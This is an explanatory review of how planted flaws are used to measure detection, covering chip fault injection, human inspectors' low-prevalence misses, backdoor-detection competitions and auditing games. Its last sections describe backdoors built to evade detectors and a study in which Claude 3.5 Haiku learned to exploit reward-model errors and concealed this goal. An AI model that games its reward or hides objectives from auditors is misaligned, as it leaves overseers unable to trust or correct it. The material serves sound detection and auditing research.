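The margin of error shrinks as the true coverage moves away from 50%. A sample of 9,604 injections has a margin of one percentage point at 50% coverage but about 0.2 points at 99%, so it can confirm high coverage more precisely than the one-point figure suggests. The 0.2-point margin assumes that every injection counts towards the coverage. If 85% of the faults have no effect, about 1,440 remain and the margin grows to 0.5 points.

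A sample that is large enough for a whole system can also be too small for its parts. Ruospo and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, by injecting all 17,174,144 possible stuck-at faults in its weights, which took about 37 days. At 99% confidence, the formula gave a sample size of 16,625 injections for the whole network, of which only 27 fell in the first layer. The margin of error for individual layers averaged 1.57%, although the target was 1%. Sampling each layer separately reduced the average to 0.19% but required 307,650 injections.

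Engineers can inject fewer faults by concentrating on those whose effects are hard to predict. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) observed that the effect of flipping a bit depends on the number that contains it. They divided the stored numbers into ranges, gave more injections to ranges that were common or had uncertain effects, and needed up to 72.1 times fewer injections than an earlier method. They say they did not assess whether single-bit flips are realistic.

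### Campaigns on hardware for neural networks

In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) tested a neural-network accelerator for satellites, where radiation is a constant problem. In its protected mode, two halves of the chip do the same calculation, and the chip repeats any step on which they disagree. The researchers simulated the circuit at the level of individual logic gates and injected 100,000 flips per scenario, each at a random place and time.

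Without protection, 6.5% to 7.6% of the flips led to a wrong result. The higher figure came from a calculation that kept more of the circuit busy. With protection, the share fell to between 0.20% and 0.25%, and the chip corrected every error it detected. Most of the remaining wrong results came from faults in the protective circuits themselves. With 100,000 injections, the margin of error for a share of 0.20% is about 0.03 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the improvement.

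These were all brief, single flips, whereas defects in a worn or badly made chip persist. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, used more than three million hours of simulator time to study persistent "stuck-at" faults in a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). They recorded about 28,000 cases in which the hardware reported an error or the program hung, and 25,000 of silent corruption. When a fault altered an output value's bits, it changed only one bit in fewer than 40% of cases, compared with 72% to 98% in earlier studies of ordinary processors. A campaign that injects only single-bit flips therefore misses most of the effects these faults have on a GPU's output.

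The group also found that only 1% of the corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", the special values that software checks often look for. Such checks could still catch more than 1% of the faults, because one fault can corrupt thousands of values and a single special value may be enough to raise an alarm.

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) tested how well one such check protects the training of language models. The check skips a training step when the model's error score becomes infinite or "not a number". They simulated stuck-at faults in Nvidia's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then reproduced patterns that had escaped the chip's own protections in 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a model that predicted text as well as usual, though some models with near-normal predictions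 still did worse on other language tests. The check prevented many crashes, but some runs produced a worse model without triggering it. In one 16-bit number format, 11% of the smaller model's runs finished with measurably changed performance, compared with 0.5% in an 8-bit format, where more runs crashed.

Even a perfect detection score may apply to only one kind of fault. In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026), one check caught all 60 faults injected into a GPU's matrix circuits, but another check caught none of 10 faults whose errors stayed within a single row of the output.

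### Weighting by how often faults occur

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the failure rate that a check detects, so a common fault must count for more than a rare one. If a check catches nine of ten kinds of fault but the tenth causes half of all failures, the check's coverage is 50%.

Texas Instruments (2021) gives the figures for a chip used in car data networks. The last column is the failure rate that remains after the safety mechanisms:

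| Source of failure | Failures per billion hours | Single-point fault metric | Remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, permanent | 8.13 | 69.36% | 2.49 |
| Silicon, transient | 1.20 | 50.00% | 0.60 |
| Package | 9.74 | 94.06% | 0.58 |
| Whole chip | 19.08 | 80.75% | 3.67 |

The correct figure is 81%, compared with 71% for a simple average of the three percentages, because the package causes about half of the failures and the checks handle those best. Each source's share of the failures depends on where the chip operates, and a later data sheet from Texas Instruments (2022) calculates the failure rate from environmental conditions that the user enters. If harsher conditions doubled the rate of permanent faults in the silicon and changed nothing else, the metric would fall to about 77% with the same checks.

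These weights come from field records, accelerated ageing tests and physical models, not from fault injection. Researchers can also use a stand-in, such as the silicon area that Tyagi and colleagues used to choose their stuck-at faults. The team had less evidence about how often a defect disturbs training. Defects that acted on 1% of training steps or fewer made no measurable difference to how well the finished model predicted text, and its predictions got worse only at 5% and above. The share of runs that ended with normal predictions therefore depends partly on how many runs the team did at each rate.

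Protection can also change how many faults occur. Tedeschi and colleagues report that the satellite chip's protected mode eliminates about 96% of wrong results, but this figure is per injected flip. The protected chip is 15% larger and took 1.9 times as long on one benchmark calculation. If radiation strikes in proportion to area and time, each calculation would have about 2.2 times as many flips, and the reduction in wrong results per calculation would be closer to 91%.

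### Design errors

Diagnostic coverage applies to *random hardware failures*, such as a worn-out transistor or a particle strike, which affect individual chips at unpredictable times. The standards classify design errors, including all software bugs, as *systematic* faults, which are present in every copy from the start and cause a failure whenever the right conditions arise.

A fault-injection campaign cannot sample design errors in the same way. Ruospo and colleagues could list every stuck-at fault in their network, but nobody can list every mistake a designer might make or say how often each occurs. Safety mechanisms may also miss these errors. If the designers of the satellite accelerator had made the same mistake in both halves of the circuit, both would produce the same wrong answer and the comparison would detect nothing.

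The standards therefore regulate how people develop the system. The software part of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) sets requirements for changing software and for development tools, including compilers, testing tools and version control systems. It recommends stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers rate the result as a *systematic capability* from 1 to 4, which expresses confidence that the development process was rigorous enough for the corresponding SIL. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the third edition will distinguish this rating more clearly from the SIL and add more detailed requirements for staff competence and the independence of safety assessors.

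This rating is not based on a measured detection rate. A company can follow every required step without knowing what share of its design errors the reviews and tests caught. To find out, it would have to plant design errors, as mutation analysis does, and show that they resemble the ones that occur naturally.

The built-in checks can contain design errors too. According to Analog Devices, IEC 62061, a related standard for machinery, treats the checks as separate functions with their own requirements for avoiding systematic failures. The checks must either match the systematic capability and failure rate of the safety function they monitor or be tested every two years.

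## Human inspectors miss more when flaws are rare

Human inspectors miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare, whereas a check built into a chip responds to a given fault in the same way however rare faults are. Psychologists call this human tendency the *low-prevalence effect*. Because of it, an inspector's measured detection rate depends on how common flaws were during the test, and planting experiments usually contain far more flaws than real work does.

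Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a little like X-rays of luggage, and told them after each answer whether they were right. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

### Sensitivity and criterion

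Such a rise in misses could mean that people get worse at telling targets from other objects, or that they become more reluctant to report one. *Signal detection theory* separates these two explanations. It assumes that each item gives the inspector some amount of evidence of a flaw, and that the amounts for clean and flawed items follow two bell curves of equal width. The inspector reports a flaw whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff.

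The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity*, *d′*. (Medical statisticians use the same word for the detection rate *d*, which is a different quantity.) The position of the cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is the *criterion*, *c*. Both follow from the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

$$d' = z(d) - z(f) \qquad c = -\frac{z(d) + z(f)}{2}$$

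Here *z* converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A stricter criterion lowers both *d* and *f*, so if *d* falls and *f* does not, sensitivity has fallen.

The data in Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), show the difference. Ten people searched for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds, with no feedback. The last two columns apply the formulas to the group's average rates:

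| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled, but sensitivity stayed the same. The close match in sensitivity is partly luck, since each false-alarm rate comes from only four to seven false alarms, but the result also holds in larger collections of data. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion for reporting a target was stricter at low prevalence by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity differed by only 0.13, with an interval that included zero. The shift in criterion was not reliably smaller for professional screeners and radiologists than for novices.

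The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals are more likely to publish striking results. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis.

### Stopping too soon

An inspector can also miss a flaw by giving up before looking at it. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account in which rare targets raise the amount of evidence people need to call an item a target and shorten the time they search before answering "nothing here". Fleck and Mitroff found that people answered about a quarter of a second faster in the searches leading up to a miss than in those leading up to a hit.

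Eye tracking can show whether people who missed a target never looked at it or looked at it without reporting it. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched displays of 24 items for either of two rare letters and missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at the target in 18% of the displays that had one, and in another 14% they looked straight at it but didn't report it. When they correctly answered that there was no target, they had looked at only 16 or 17 of the 24 items on average. This part of the experiment didn't include a condition in which targets were common, so it can't show how much of each kind of miss was due to rarity.

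Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early stopping as the explanation when the display moves. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses primarily to lapses of attention.

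### Slips, radiologists and the clinic

Fleck and Mitroff thought that most of the extra misses happened because people who had seen hundreds of displays with no tool pressed "absent" out of habit, then realised a moment later that they had seen one. They let a second group of ten people press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools at the three levels of prevalence, much like the first group. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Signal detection theory can't distinguish such slips from reluctance to report a tool, because both produce more misses and fewer false alarms.

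The difference between 4% and 10% was not statistically significant, but an experiment with only ten people could easily have failed to detect a real effect. Wolfe's group replied with experiments on realistic X-ray images of luggage, in which observers still missed more targets when targets were rare, even when they could correct their answers. Slips seem to explain much of this effect in quick, easy searches and less of it in hard ones.

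Radiologists work more slowly, typically spending 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and the evidence on whether they miss more at low prevalence is mixed. A 2003 laboratory study by Gur and others found that prevalence did not affect their accuracy, measured by AUROC. But AUROC stays the same when a reader only becomes less willing to report an abnormality. When Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in criterion. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that even novices did not miss more at low prevalence, possibly because the task was easy.

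The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service, under fictitious names. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case as out of place. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours:

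| | Cancers missed | False alarms on normal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. By the formulas above, the criterion was about 0.4 higher in the clinic and sensitivity was about 0.4 lower, though 100 cases are too few to establish the difference in sensitivity.

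The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there. Anyone applying a laboratory detection rate to a clinic doesn't need to separate the causes, because all of these differences will affect the result. The planted cases included cancers that earlier readers had overlooked, so the 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate.

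### Very rare kinds of flaw

Detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as on how often any target appears. Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a mobile game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Thirty of the 78 items were that rare.

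Players also had the fewest chances to learn what the rarest items look like, so caution may not explain the whole gap. Real inspectors also get few chances to learn what the rarest flaws look like. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, gives the medical example of a distortion of the breast's structure that can indicate cancer. It appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, whereas about 0.5% show cancer of some kind. A test that plants plenty of common flaws may therefore be a poor measure of an inspector's chance of noticing an unusual one.

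### Planting threats in real luggage

Many countries require airport security to plant fake threats during normal work. *Threat image projection* adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns at once that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Like the mammography study, this method measures detection in the real setting. But it also makes threats more common, so it may improve the performance it is meant to measure.

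That side effect could be useful, because few other remedies have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and others tried in 2007, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of searches with feedback and frequent targets increased detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

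Becker and colleagues scattered the extra searches through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, increased detection in the original 250 about as much as a single burst did. False alarms did not detectably rise. In the eye-tracking experiment, misses fell from 32% to 24%.

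The benefit did not extend to other targets. When people had to look for both T and O but every planted display contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. In the eye-tracking experiment, planted displays made people look earlier at items resembling the letter planted most often, but did not make them look at more items. If projected threats work in the same way, a screener who sees many projected handguns may get better at finding handguns but no better at finding an unfamiliar explosive.

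Feedback seems to matter because people learn from it how common targets are. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people received feedback after every search, which at low prevalence mostly confirms that nothing was there. Feedback given only on planted targets makes targets seem more common. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a more direct approach, exaggerating how many cancers people had missed in a simulated mammography task. According to Caruso and colleagues, this made people too ready to report cancer.

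Changing the task also helps. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people picked out the item most similar to a target in every display, whether or not a target was present, and the effect became much smaller. Airport screeners using this method would pick out a suspicious object in every bag. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back.

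*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. Double reading is expensive, though, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it reduces the low-prevalence effect.

In a covert test, an investigator tries to carry a physical object through a checkpoint. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95% in undercover tests at US airports. Screeners could do far better than this on projected images without either figure being wrong, because a projected image tests only whether the person at the screen recognises a picture from a stored collection. A covert test involves the whole checkpoint, including the scanners and any hand search, and the investigator can choose an unfamiliar object and hide it well.

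### Using a rate measured at 50% prevalence

A detection rate measured when half of the items are flawed will usually overstate the rate in service. Suppose an inspector has the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues found, 7% in such a test and 30% in service, and finds 70 native flaws at work. Mills's formula, with the test's detection rate of 93%, gives a total of about 75 native flaws, leaving 5 undiscovered. The actual total would be 100, leaving 30 undiscovered. The test will probably overstate the false-alarm rate too, so the inspector will seem readier to report flaws than they are in service.

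No standard correction exists, because the shift depends on the task, the feedback and the prevalence. The shift grows as the gap in prevalence widens. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed used a low prevalence of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%. Breast screening finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

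Planting flaws at a realistic rate instead is slow. At 1% prevalence, an inspector would have to examine 5,900 items to encounter the 59 planted flaws needed to show a miss rate below 5%. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that researchers might safely use more targets to save time, but their suggestion depended on the prevalence effect disappearing when people can correct their answers. Planting flaws in normal work, as Evans and colleagues did, is more practical because the inspector has to examine the clean items anyway.

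### AI assistants and AI reviewers

An AI tool that marks suspicious items for a person to check may not remove the effect. If flaws are rare, most of the tool's alarms may be false, so real flaws are still uncommon among the items the person checks. Caruso and colleagues mention AI cues among the factors that can alter the effect, but did not include them in their analysis.

It is less clear whether AI reviewers also become more reluctant to flag flaws when flaws are rare. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) examined language models used as judges to detect hidden manipulation in other models' answers, and found that few of their alarms would be correct when manipulation is rare. But it calculated this with Bayes' rule from the judges' existing error rates, which assumes that rarity does not change those rates as it does in people.

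In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) had three small language models repeatedly call a software tool that failed at rates from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, at 28 words, when 1 call in 20 failed, and leveled off at 17 to 19 words at the three rarest rates. Random sampling had produced no failures at those three rates, so Mao ran a second experiment that guaranteed one. The study measured explanation length and the models' stated confidence, so it gives no detection rate.

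A direct test would hide the same planted flaws among a few clean items and among many, and compare how often the AI reviewer found them. The result may depend on whether the reviewer has information that flaws are rare. A model that examines each item in a separate session has no record of earlier items, so a long run of clean ones cannot make it more cautious. A model could get that information by reading hundreds of items in one session, or from instructions that state that flaws are rare.

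## Competitions to detect backdoors in neural networks

A *backdoor*, or *trojan*, is behaviour trained into a neural network that appears only when a chosen *trigger* is present. For example, a network might read ordinary street signs correctly but label any sign with a small green polygon as a speed limit sign. Ordinary tests miss this because their images don't contain the polygon. Many companies use networks that somebody else trained, often without seeing the training data, so they need a way to check a finished network. To measure how well such checks work, organisers plant backdoors in hundreds of networks and hold competitions to detect them.

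### How a competition works

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began the TrojAI programme in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), reports a total of 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors.

In a typical round, the organisers trained networks for one kind of task and split them into three sets. They published the training set, with labels showing which networks had backdoors. Entrants used it to build a detector and submitted the program to NIST, which ran it without internet access on a hidden test set. The program had to give the probability that each network contained a backdoor. NIST kept the third set, the holdout set, to check whether entrants had tuned their detectors to the test set through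 repeated submissions.

False alarms were a major problem throughout. A badly trained network makes consistent mistakes, as a backdoored one does, and some small changes to an input, called *adversarial examples*, can cause errors in a network that has no backdoor. The organisers therefore tried to make their networks accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. This made the competition fairer, but the clean controls were probably easier to recognise as clean than ordinary networks would be. Networks can also learn exploitable shortcuts without anyone planting them, such as associating cows with grass. In one 2021 round, some of the networks labelled clean were poisoned.

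NIST first scored entrants by *cross-entropy*:

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Here *p* is the probability that the detector gives for a backdoor, and *y* is 1 if the network has one and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. The target in early rounds was half of that, which a detector would reach by always giving the right answer a probability of 71%. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A detector that gives a clean network a 99.9% probability of a backdoor scores 6.9 on that network, ten times the score for answering 50%.

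Entrants learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and the programme later switched to AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the networks. A detector can therefore score well on AUROC even if its probabilities are unreliable. In a 2023 round, six detectors from one team had a near-perfect average AUROC of 0.999, but their average cross-entropy of 0.45 missed the old target.

### Reconstructing the trigger

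One family of detectors searches for a change to the input that would act as a trigger. The best-known example is *Neural Cleanse*, from 2019. It replaces part of an image *x* with a pattern *δ*, using a mask *m* that is 0 where the original pixel stays and 1 where the pattern replaces it:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\delta$$

For each class *t* that the network *f* can output, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

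$$\sum_{x} \text{loss}\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to class *t*. The second grows with the size of the patch, and *λ* sets their relative weight. Making a clean network label every sign as a speed limit usually takes a large patch, but a network with a backdoor needs only a small one. If nine classes need patches of 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth needs 8, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

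This method relies on the shortcut that the backdoor creates, so it doesn't need other backdoored networks to learn from. But adversarial examples and accidental shortcuts can produce small patches too. The search also takes a lot of computation. It is harder with text, because an optimiser can adjust a pixel gradually but not a word.

### Training a detector on other networks

Another approach treats detection as a classification problem in which each example is a whole network. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, used one of the simplest possible classifiers. Most of the networks they tested had started as copies of a public network, which the organisers then trained further. They subtracted the public network's weights, leaving only what the further training had changed, and rescaled the result. They then kept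 the 1,000 weights that best separated clean from backdoored networks in the training set, and fitted

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \theta + b)}}$$

where *θ* is the list of selected weights, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from the training set.

It isn't clear what trace this classifier detects. Huster and colleagues found that the average size of a network's weights didn't separate backdoored networks from clean ones at all, though one might expect backdoored networks to have larger weights because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights contain some information about the backdoor. Without an explanation of the trace, nobody can predict which other ways of planting a backdoor would leave it.

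The method generally needs about 50 labelled networks of the same design. It also has trouble with networks trained from random starting weights, because two such networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them largely solves this but loses some information.

Other trained detectors use a network's outputs. *MNTD* (Meta-Neural Trojan Detection) feeds the same inputs to every network and trains a classifier on the outputs, adjusting the inputs to make the outputs more informative. It therefore doesn't need access to the weights, but it works only if the backdoor affects the network's outputs on inputs that lack the trigger.

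### Examining internal activations

A neuron's *activation* is its value while the network processes an input. A backdoor works only if some neurons respond to the trigger and push the output towards the target class. A detector called *ABS* changes the activation of individual neurons to find any that can push many different inputs into the same class.

*Activation clustering* compares a network's activations on examples with the same label. If some images labeled "speed limit" are really stop signs with a green polygon, their activations tend to form a separate group. The method requires examples that contain the trigger. An auditor checking training data may have some, but competition entrants don't.

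A related method measures how strongly each part of the input influences the output, because a backdoor can give some features too much influence. Reese and colleagues report that a detector using this method reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 on networks that recognise malicious PDF files. They add that it may not suit tasks such as finding objects in images, where triggers usually leave no such clear sign.

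### Results in TrojAI

Detectors did well from the start. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* lists a best AUROC of 0.97 on the holdout set in 2020. Huster and colleagues later ran their method on six rounds and compared it with the best other entry in each:

| Round | Task | AUROC, Huster and colleagues | AUROC, best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2022) | Finding objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
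| 11 (2022) | Classifying images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 (2023) | Finding objects in images | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 (2023) | Acting in a simulated world | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 (2023) | Answering questions about a text | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 (2023) | Acting in a simulated world | 0.89 | 1.00 |

When many submissions are scored on the same test set, the highest score usually overstates slightly how good that submission is. But Reese and colleagues compared several teams' results from a 2021 round and found that scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set. Scores on the published training set were often better than on either.

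Some later rounds were harder. In a March 2024 round on networks that detect malicious internet traffic, the three best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.81. In an August 2024 round on networks that analyse Windows malware, the five best averaged 0.72. Comparing rounds doesn't show whether detectors improved, because the organisers tried to make each round harder than the last and released fewer training networks over time.

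Detectors with a high AUROC can also miss many of the backdoors that use one kind of trigger. In a 2021 round on recognising names in text, Reese and colleagues analysed 16 of the better detectors, whose AUROC averaged 0.90. They were right about 90% of the time on most networks, but caught only 47% of the backdoors with one type of word trigger. The report gives a margin of 3.5 percentage points for this figure, based on 768 results, but these came from 16 detectors examining the same 48 networks, so the true uncertainty is larger.

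### Less conspicuous backdoors

Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe a 2022 competition with backdoors that the organisers had deliberately made harder to detect. The main track had 3,000 image classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and entrants received 1,000 with labels. In a separate track, entrants tried to plant backdoors in small networks that read handwritten digits, and to do so without alerting a set of standard detectors. The organisers used one of the three best methods from that track to make 1,000 networks for a final round. The table gives the AUROC of three well-known detectors and the best entry:

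| | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.9998 |
| Final round | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The planting track shows how much the standard detectors had depended on backdoors being conspicuous. The best of them had an AUROC of 0.94 on ordinary backdoors, 0.74 on the organisers' less conspicuous version, and between 0.49 and 0.54 on the three best entries. The scoring exaggerated the entrants' success because it rewarded them for pushing some detectors below 0.5, even though reversing the scores of a detector with an AUROC of 0.2 gives 0.8. MNTD, however, did fall to chance.

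MNTD failed even though the organisers had trained it on backdoored networks from the same entry. A detector therefore has to examine the right property of a network as well as learn from the right examples. These backdoors left little trace in the networks' responses to MNTD's inputs, but a clear one in the weights. One of the two teams with a perfect score in the final round trained a classifier directly on the weights, and the winners of the main track used simple summary statistics of each layer's weights.

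A company that buys one network from an unknown supplier can't expect the near-perfect scores, because it has no labelled networks made by the same attacker. Neural Cleanse doesn't need labelled networks, but it scored only 0.74 and 0.60. Better methods of the same type existed by then, and some entrants used them, so a buyer might do better.

Even a correct detection may give the buyer little to act on. Entrants in another track knew that all the networks had backdoors, and their task was to mark where in the image each trigger went. For the best entry, the marked and true areas overlapped in only 28% of the total area they covered.

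There is also a theoretical limit. Goldwasser and others proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect efficiently.

### Scores on networks made differently

NIST warns that a leaderboard score indicates performance only on that dataset. The clearest example is round 13 of TrojAI, where the training and test networks differed in their triggers and in other ways. Huster and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.52 in that round, compared with 0.89 to 1.00 in the other five. Its cross-entropy was 1.14, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The method was therefore often confident and wrong, and an auditor could not have told this from its output.

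An unfamiliar trigger alone does not always have this effect. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to classify pictures of clothing, using two different triggers. They trained their detector on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other, which were otherwise made in the same way. With sorted weights, the AUROC was 0.97 to 1.00 in three of the four tests and 0.83 in the fourth. These results suggest that the detector had learned traces of the training process that both triggers shared, and that the other differences in round 13 may have mattered more than the triggers.

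Reese and colleagues also tested detectors from each of rounds 2, 3 and 4 on networks from the other two. One team's detectors did well in round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4, while another's did well only in round 4. A third team improved over time, and some of its round 4 detectors also worked well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. All three rounds used image classifiers, and the report says that methods often fail when moved from images to text without substantial changes.

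An earlier test gave similar results. *Odyssey* (2020) introduced a new collection of backdoored networks and tried existing detectors on it. MNTD, which uses only the networks' outputs, was right 64% of the time. Another detector, STRIP, did poorly because it relies on the trigger always appearing in the same place in the image, but here its position was random.

Trigger reconstruction may be less sensitive to such changes, because it doesn't depend on a training set in the same way. According to Huster and colleagues, only one method had an AUROC above 0.8 in round 13, and it used a form of trigger reconstruction. Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially for larger networks.

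### Language models

The methods have worked much less well on large language models. In TrojAI's October 2024 round, every detector had an AUROC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0. Entrants had only 11 labelled models to learn from, far fewer than the 50 or so that Huster and colleagues' method needs, so we can't tell from this round how well the same detectors would do with more. But training hundreds of large models would be very expensive. Reese and colleagues also think the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible. An attacker can also use a topic or the context of a conversation as the trigger, instead of a fixed phrase.

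The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge gave entrants language models with backdoors, along with the harmful text that each trigger would produce, and asked them to find the triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues took part, and their paper *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it was much easier to find some phrase that produced the harmful text than to find the one the organisers had planted. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the phrases from one entrant's best run produced the harmful text 98.7% of the time, but scored only 0.167 out of 1 for how well they matched the planted triggers. Random sentences scored 0.14, because short phrases often share a few words by chance.

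If a search can make a model produce almost any text, it will probably succeed on a clean model too. Its success is then not evidence of a backdoor, which is a serious problem for trigger reconstruction. The challenge did not measure this problem, because the task was to recover triggers, not to tell backdoored models from clean ones. An auditor also usually wouldn't know the harmful text in advance.

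In a more recent exercise, *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, a red team trained pairs of similar models, one of which had learned a hidden harmful behaviour, and a blue team had to identify it. With image classifiers, methods based on adversarial examples identified the right model every time, but the blue team had hints from the red team. Random guessing would have been right half the time, and an auditor with a single model has no clean version to compare it with. Few of these methods transferred to language models, where the blue team needed some hints about the kind of behaviour to look for.

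## Auditing games with human investigators

Because automatic detectors have worked poorly on large language models, AI developers and a government institute have also tested how well people find planted flaws in them. They use an *auditing game*, in which a *red team* plants flaws in models and a *blue team* investigates the models without knowing what the flaws are. Researchers call a model trained to misbehave for such tests a *model organism*, after the animals biologists breed for experiments.

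### One model with a hidden objective

In the game described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the red team gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku an unwanted goal. Companies train chatbots partly with a *reward model*, a second AI system that is meant to score the chatbot's answers as human judges would. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It taught Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku then exploited the other five too, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models and not just 47 separate habits. Haiku did not reveal this goal when asked.

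Four teams investigated the model separately, and three of them also had a representative sample of its training data. After each team's open-ended investigation, the organisers showed the team one of the 52 behaviours and asked why the model did this and what else it did for the same reason. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list the 52 errors.

The three teams with training data answered correctly and the fourth failed. The decisive evidence was a very small part of that data, which described the errors. A team that found it could copy the list of errors or ask the model about reward models. The model's output also contained hints, including a self-rating of 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started its answer with text from an imaginary private notepad, the rest of the answer sometimes revealed that the model was avoiding any mention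 of reward models.

The best team found the data after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched the active features until it found one that also responded to the documents about reward models. Anthropic later used the same sentence in an ordinary search of the training data by meaning and found the documents just as well, so the team's success does not show that the tool revealed thoughts the model was keeping to itself.

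The autoencoder did have an advantage when the auditor started from an odd behaviour, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the data for text similar to that recipe finds only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about errors in reward models, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

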